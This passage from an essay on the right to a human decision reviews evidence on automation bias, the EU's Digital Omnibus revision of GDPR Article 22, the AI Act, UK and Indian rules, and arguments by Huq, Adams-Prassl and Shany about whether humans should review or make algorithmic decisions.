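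Most of these trained specialists followed bad advice even with the image in front of them. An official with a long asylum file and a recommendation at the top may well do worse. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require humans to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. Green also thought the policies make governments more willing to use flawed tools, because people assume that someone will catch the mistakes.

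Other evidence is more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). In one of the experiments, however, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. Reviewers who overrule a machine more often when its advice doesn't match a stereotype could bring back the bias it was supposed to remove.

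In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied real decisions by staff who screen calls about child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Because of a technical fault, the county's software had shown the staff wrong risk scores for some families. They were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

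One likely reason for the difference is that the call screeners had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly assessed too. If so, a human who reviews a decision after the person affected has objected and explained her side should catch more errors than one who routinely approves the machine's output, because the objection adds new information. The safeguards in Article 22 would then work best together, since a reviewer who hasn't heard the person's view has little to go on beyond what the machine had.

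### The law in late 2026

The EU is revising Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU law on data. The proposal would have rewritten the article as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also have made clear that they can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions, and that automated decisions could become the default.

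The point about contracts could change when a human becomes involved. An online lender, for example, might be able to employ people to assess loans but prefer to use software. On a strict reading of the present law, automating the assessment isn't necessary for the contract, so the lender needs the applicant's consent or legal authority. Under the Commission's version, the software could refuse her first, and a person would look at her application only if she objected, which many people would not do.

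The member states resisted part of this. An April note on their negotiations, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and moves the point about contracts to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. The recital in the May draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would also have organisations choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) regrets that the clarification about contracts is no longer in the binding text and that a board of national regulators would set the criteria for automated decisions based on profiling.

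The member states agreed on their negotiating position for the whole package on October 21, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the German news site netzpolitik.org expects the European Parliament to adopt its own position in February 2027. The two sides will then have to agree on a text, so the current Article 22 remains in force for now.

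The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even when a human makes the final decision. The systems it lists as high-risk include those that help officials examine asylum claims or award benefits, and those that help judges apply the law. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use them must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision made with such a system ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't entitle her to have a human decide.

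Most of these duties don't apply yet. Barczentewicz reports that a deal between Parliament and the member states in May 2026 moved the start date for high-risk uses such as asylum and benefits to December 2, 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. Digital Policy Alert records that Parliament voted on the deal in June. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter, which was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. But the right covers only systems classed as high-risk under the postponed rules, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it before the end of 2027.

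Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22, largely moving from a ban with exceptions to a right to contest decisions afterwards. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally automate significant decisions, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. A decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers.

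### India's draft rules for courts

India's Supreme Court has proposed going much further than Article 22, at least in the country's courts. Its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published in June, would make AI "strictly subservient to human judgment". No court could reach a judgment, order or finding of fact through an algorithm alone. No authority could relax this prohibition, and the draft has no exception for litigants who consent.

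The draft would also forbid courts to use AI to score anybody's risk of absconding or reoffending, their eligibility for bail or their credibility as a witness. The ban covers advice as well as decisions, so a judge in Delhi could not even look at a score from a model like the one Kleinberg's team built, however many people it might keep out of jail. This may do considerable harm in India, where about three-quarters of prisoners were awaiting trial in 2022, according to the National Crime Records Bureau. The ban would apply even to a model that had proved as accurate and as fair as Kleinberg's, though the Supreme Court may reasonably doubt that one trained on Indian arrest records would be.

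The draft's rules on accountability are also stricter than Europe's. An officer who decides with the help of AI would be solely accountable for the decision, and could not excuse a plainly wrong one by saying that the system was opaque or made things up. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it risks turning judges into "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system's errors, if they have to use tools they can't check. The draft reduces that risk by treating AI output as advice and requiring reasonable care to verify it. However, it also lets the responsible officer skip verification if the reasons are given in writing, and a busy court might do this often.

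The draft includes a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly, and allows its supervised use for translation, transcription, legal research and scheduling. Indian courts have good reason to want such help, given their backlog. But the rule against deciding by algorithm "alone" has the same difficulty as the word "solely" in Article 22, because a judge who reads a machine's summary of the evidence, accepts its list of precedents and signs within five minutes has still formally made the decision herself.

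### Three forms of the right

These laws protect different rights under the same name. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions entirely. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed the right in some form.

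| Form of the right | When a human decides | Main ground | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting | After the machine, if the person objects | Appeal | UK law since February 2026 |
| Opting out | Instead of the machine, if the person asks | Answerability | White House blueprint of 2022 |
| Barring machines | In every case | Grasp of the stakes | India's draft court rules |

The right to contest a decision rests on the value of appeal. It lets the state use an accurate machine for everybody and requires a human only for people who think the machine was wrong about them. But it helps only those who know about the decision and act in time. If correcting mistakes were all that mattered, a second machine could do the review, so the demand for a human reviewer needs further support. The call screeners provide a little support, since they noticed errors using information that the software didn't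 have.

An opt-out fits answerability better than later review does. An asylum seeker who opts out gets a judge who made the ruling and can defend it, while a later reviewer who merely finds no fault with the machine may not be able to defend its ruling in the same way. Answerability is also owed to her, so it makes sense to let her decide whether she wants it. In its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, quoted in The Regulatory Review, the White House said that people should be able to choose a human alternative "where appropriate".

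The opt-out also avoids an objection to the other defences of human judges, that they impose extra errors on people who would rather have the machine. With an opt-out, only people who choose the human run the extra risk. But this works less well for bail, where a mistaken release can harm someone who had no say in the choice. The opt-out could also fail in practice if the wait for a human is three years longer, or if officials suspect that anyone who avoids the machine has something to hide.

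If a life-changing ruling requires someone who grasps what it means for the person, the natural demand is to bar machines from that class of decisions. A ban is also the only form of the right that protects people who don't know they can object. Yet Susienka, who makes the strongest case for this kind of recognition, would let people choose an AI judge. To override that choice, a state needs a reason that concerns more than the individual, such as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view that citizens govern themselves partly by judging one another.

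Article 22 combines a ban, an option for people to waive it by consenting, and a right to contest the resulting decision. This combination has practical advantages, but it makes the article hard to defend or criticise as a whole, because an argument against the ban may not apply to the right to contest.

### Huq's case against the right

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports a general right. The first is that humans are more accurate, which is true of some tasks at most. The second is the person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, but officials often give no reasons either. Police rarely explain a street stop in writing, and the US Supreme Court refuses most appeals without explanation. The third is that machines don't treat people as individuals or act on proper reasons, but officials generalise about people too. The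 fourth is that automation harms society more widely, but exempting one person from a harmful system leaves that harm in place.

Huq thinks machines can plausibly take over only those decisions that the state makes in large numbers and for which it has enough historical data to make good predictions. These include welfare claims and bail but exclude many matters that now go to trial. The state makes many asylum decisions but lacks much of the data on their outcomes.

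Huq illustrates the worry about machines with a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq agrees that this is troubling, but his general answer to a flawed tool is that people are owed "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one".

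If calibration is meant only in the statistical sense, this alternative can leave individuals unprotected. A risk estimate is well calibrated in that sense if events happen as often as it predicts. Suppose a machine gives each of 1,000 asylum seekers a 5% chance of persecution at home, and 50 of them would in fact be persecuted. The estimate is perfectly calibrated, but if the state refuses all 1,000, it sends 50 people into danger, and none of them can show that the estimate was faulty. Huq also wants the decision to respect due process. If that includes a chance to show that one's own case is different, his alternative includes at least part of the right to contest. If it doesn't, Taylor would have had to wait for a better system while she needed somewhere to live.

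Coglianese restates Huq's proposal as a right to a better decision, whoever makes it, and offers some evidence that people don't always want a human. eBay has an automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers, and people who have used it are more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. However, eBay's customers are arguing over purchases and can shop elsewhere, while someone facing deportation has much more to lose and only one state to ask for protection.

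He also expects that people may one day claim a right to a *machine* decision. This is a fair challenge to defenders of human judges. A Colombian applicant who drew the harshest judge in Miami would have had good reason to ask for an accurate machine, and a rule that only humans may decide would have denied her one. An opt-out could meet her demand if it let people choose a machine over a human as well as a human over a machine.

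### Has the right failed?

The most damaging criticism of the right comes from Jeremias Adams-Prassl, who takes its aims seriously. *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) examines the purposes people have given for the right, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl would rather foster human agency by other means, with humans "before, after, and above the loop" as well as in it.

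People in each of these positions could have helped in Robodebt. Someone with the power to stop the scheme could have insisted on an answer to the legal advice before it began, people overseeing it could have audited the formula, and the fruit picker could have had a quick hearing after her debt notice. Routine human approval would have achieved much less, as the evidence on automation bias also suggests.

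But it may be too early to call Article 22 a failure. The Court of Justice ruled only in December 2023 that a score can be a decision, and only in 2025 on what a company has to explain. The Uber fine came in August 2026. Until recently, few people knew about the right and regulators seldom enforced it. Adams-Prassl's alternative, which puts humans only before and above the loop, also gives up something that the other measures can't replace, which is a person who has judged the asylum seeker's own case and can answer to her for the result.

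Defenders can also question Huq's demand for a single justification that covers every machine decision. The abstract of a talk on OxTalks, an Oxford University events site, sets out three possible foundations for the right: human dignity, the wish to be judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values. It concludes that the right is difficult but not impossible to justify, and that it "may give us considerably more than we bargained for". For example, if people are owed a judge who can grasp and explain moral reasons, some human officials would also be disqualified. The speaker thinks broader principles of justice may often achieve more than an individual right.

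In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), the international lawyer Yuval Shany asks how lawmakers have justified new human rights in the past, and finds that they have relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The right to a human decision has all three. Susienka and Tasioulas supply moral arguments, Michigan and Australia show what can go wrong, and governments on several continents have endorsed it. Huq asks that the right follow from first principles, but Shany's standard doesn't require this. However, a right can gain wide support and still be a mistake, and governments find it easy to endorse a right that they have not defined. Shany describes his criteria as mostly descriptive, so meeting them would show that the right resembles those the world has accepted before, but would leave open whether the world should accept it.

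Recognising the right to a human decision as a human right could still make a practical difference. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a legislature authorise automated decisions, and a later EU law can amend the article itself, as the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus show. A treaty could limit what legislatures may authorise. That would matter most to people such as asylum seekers, who have no vote in the country that decides their case.
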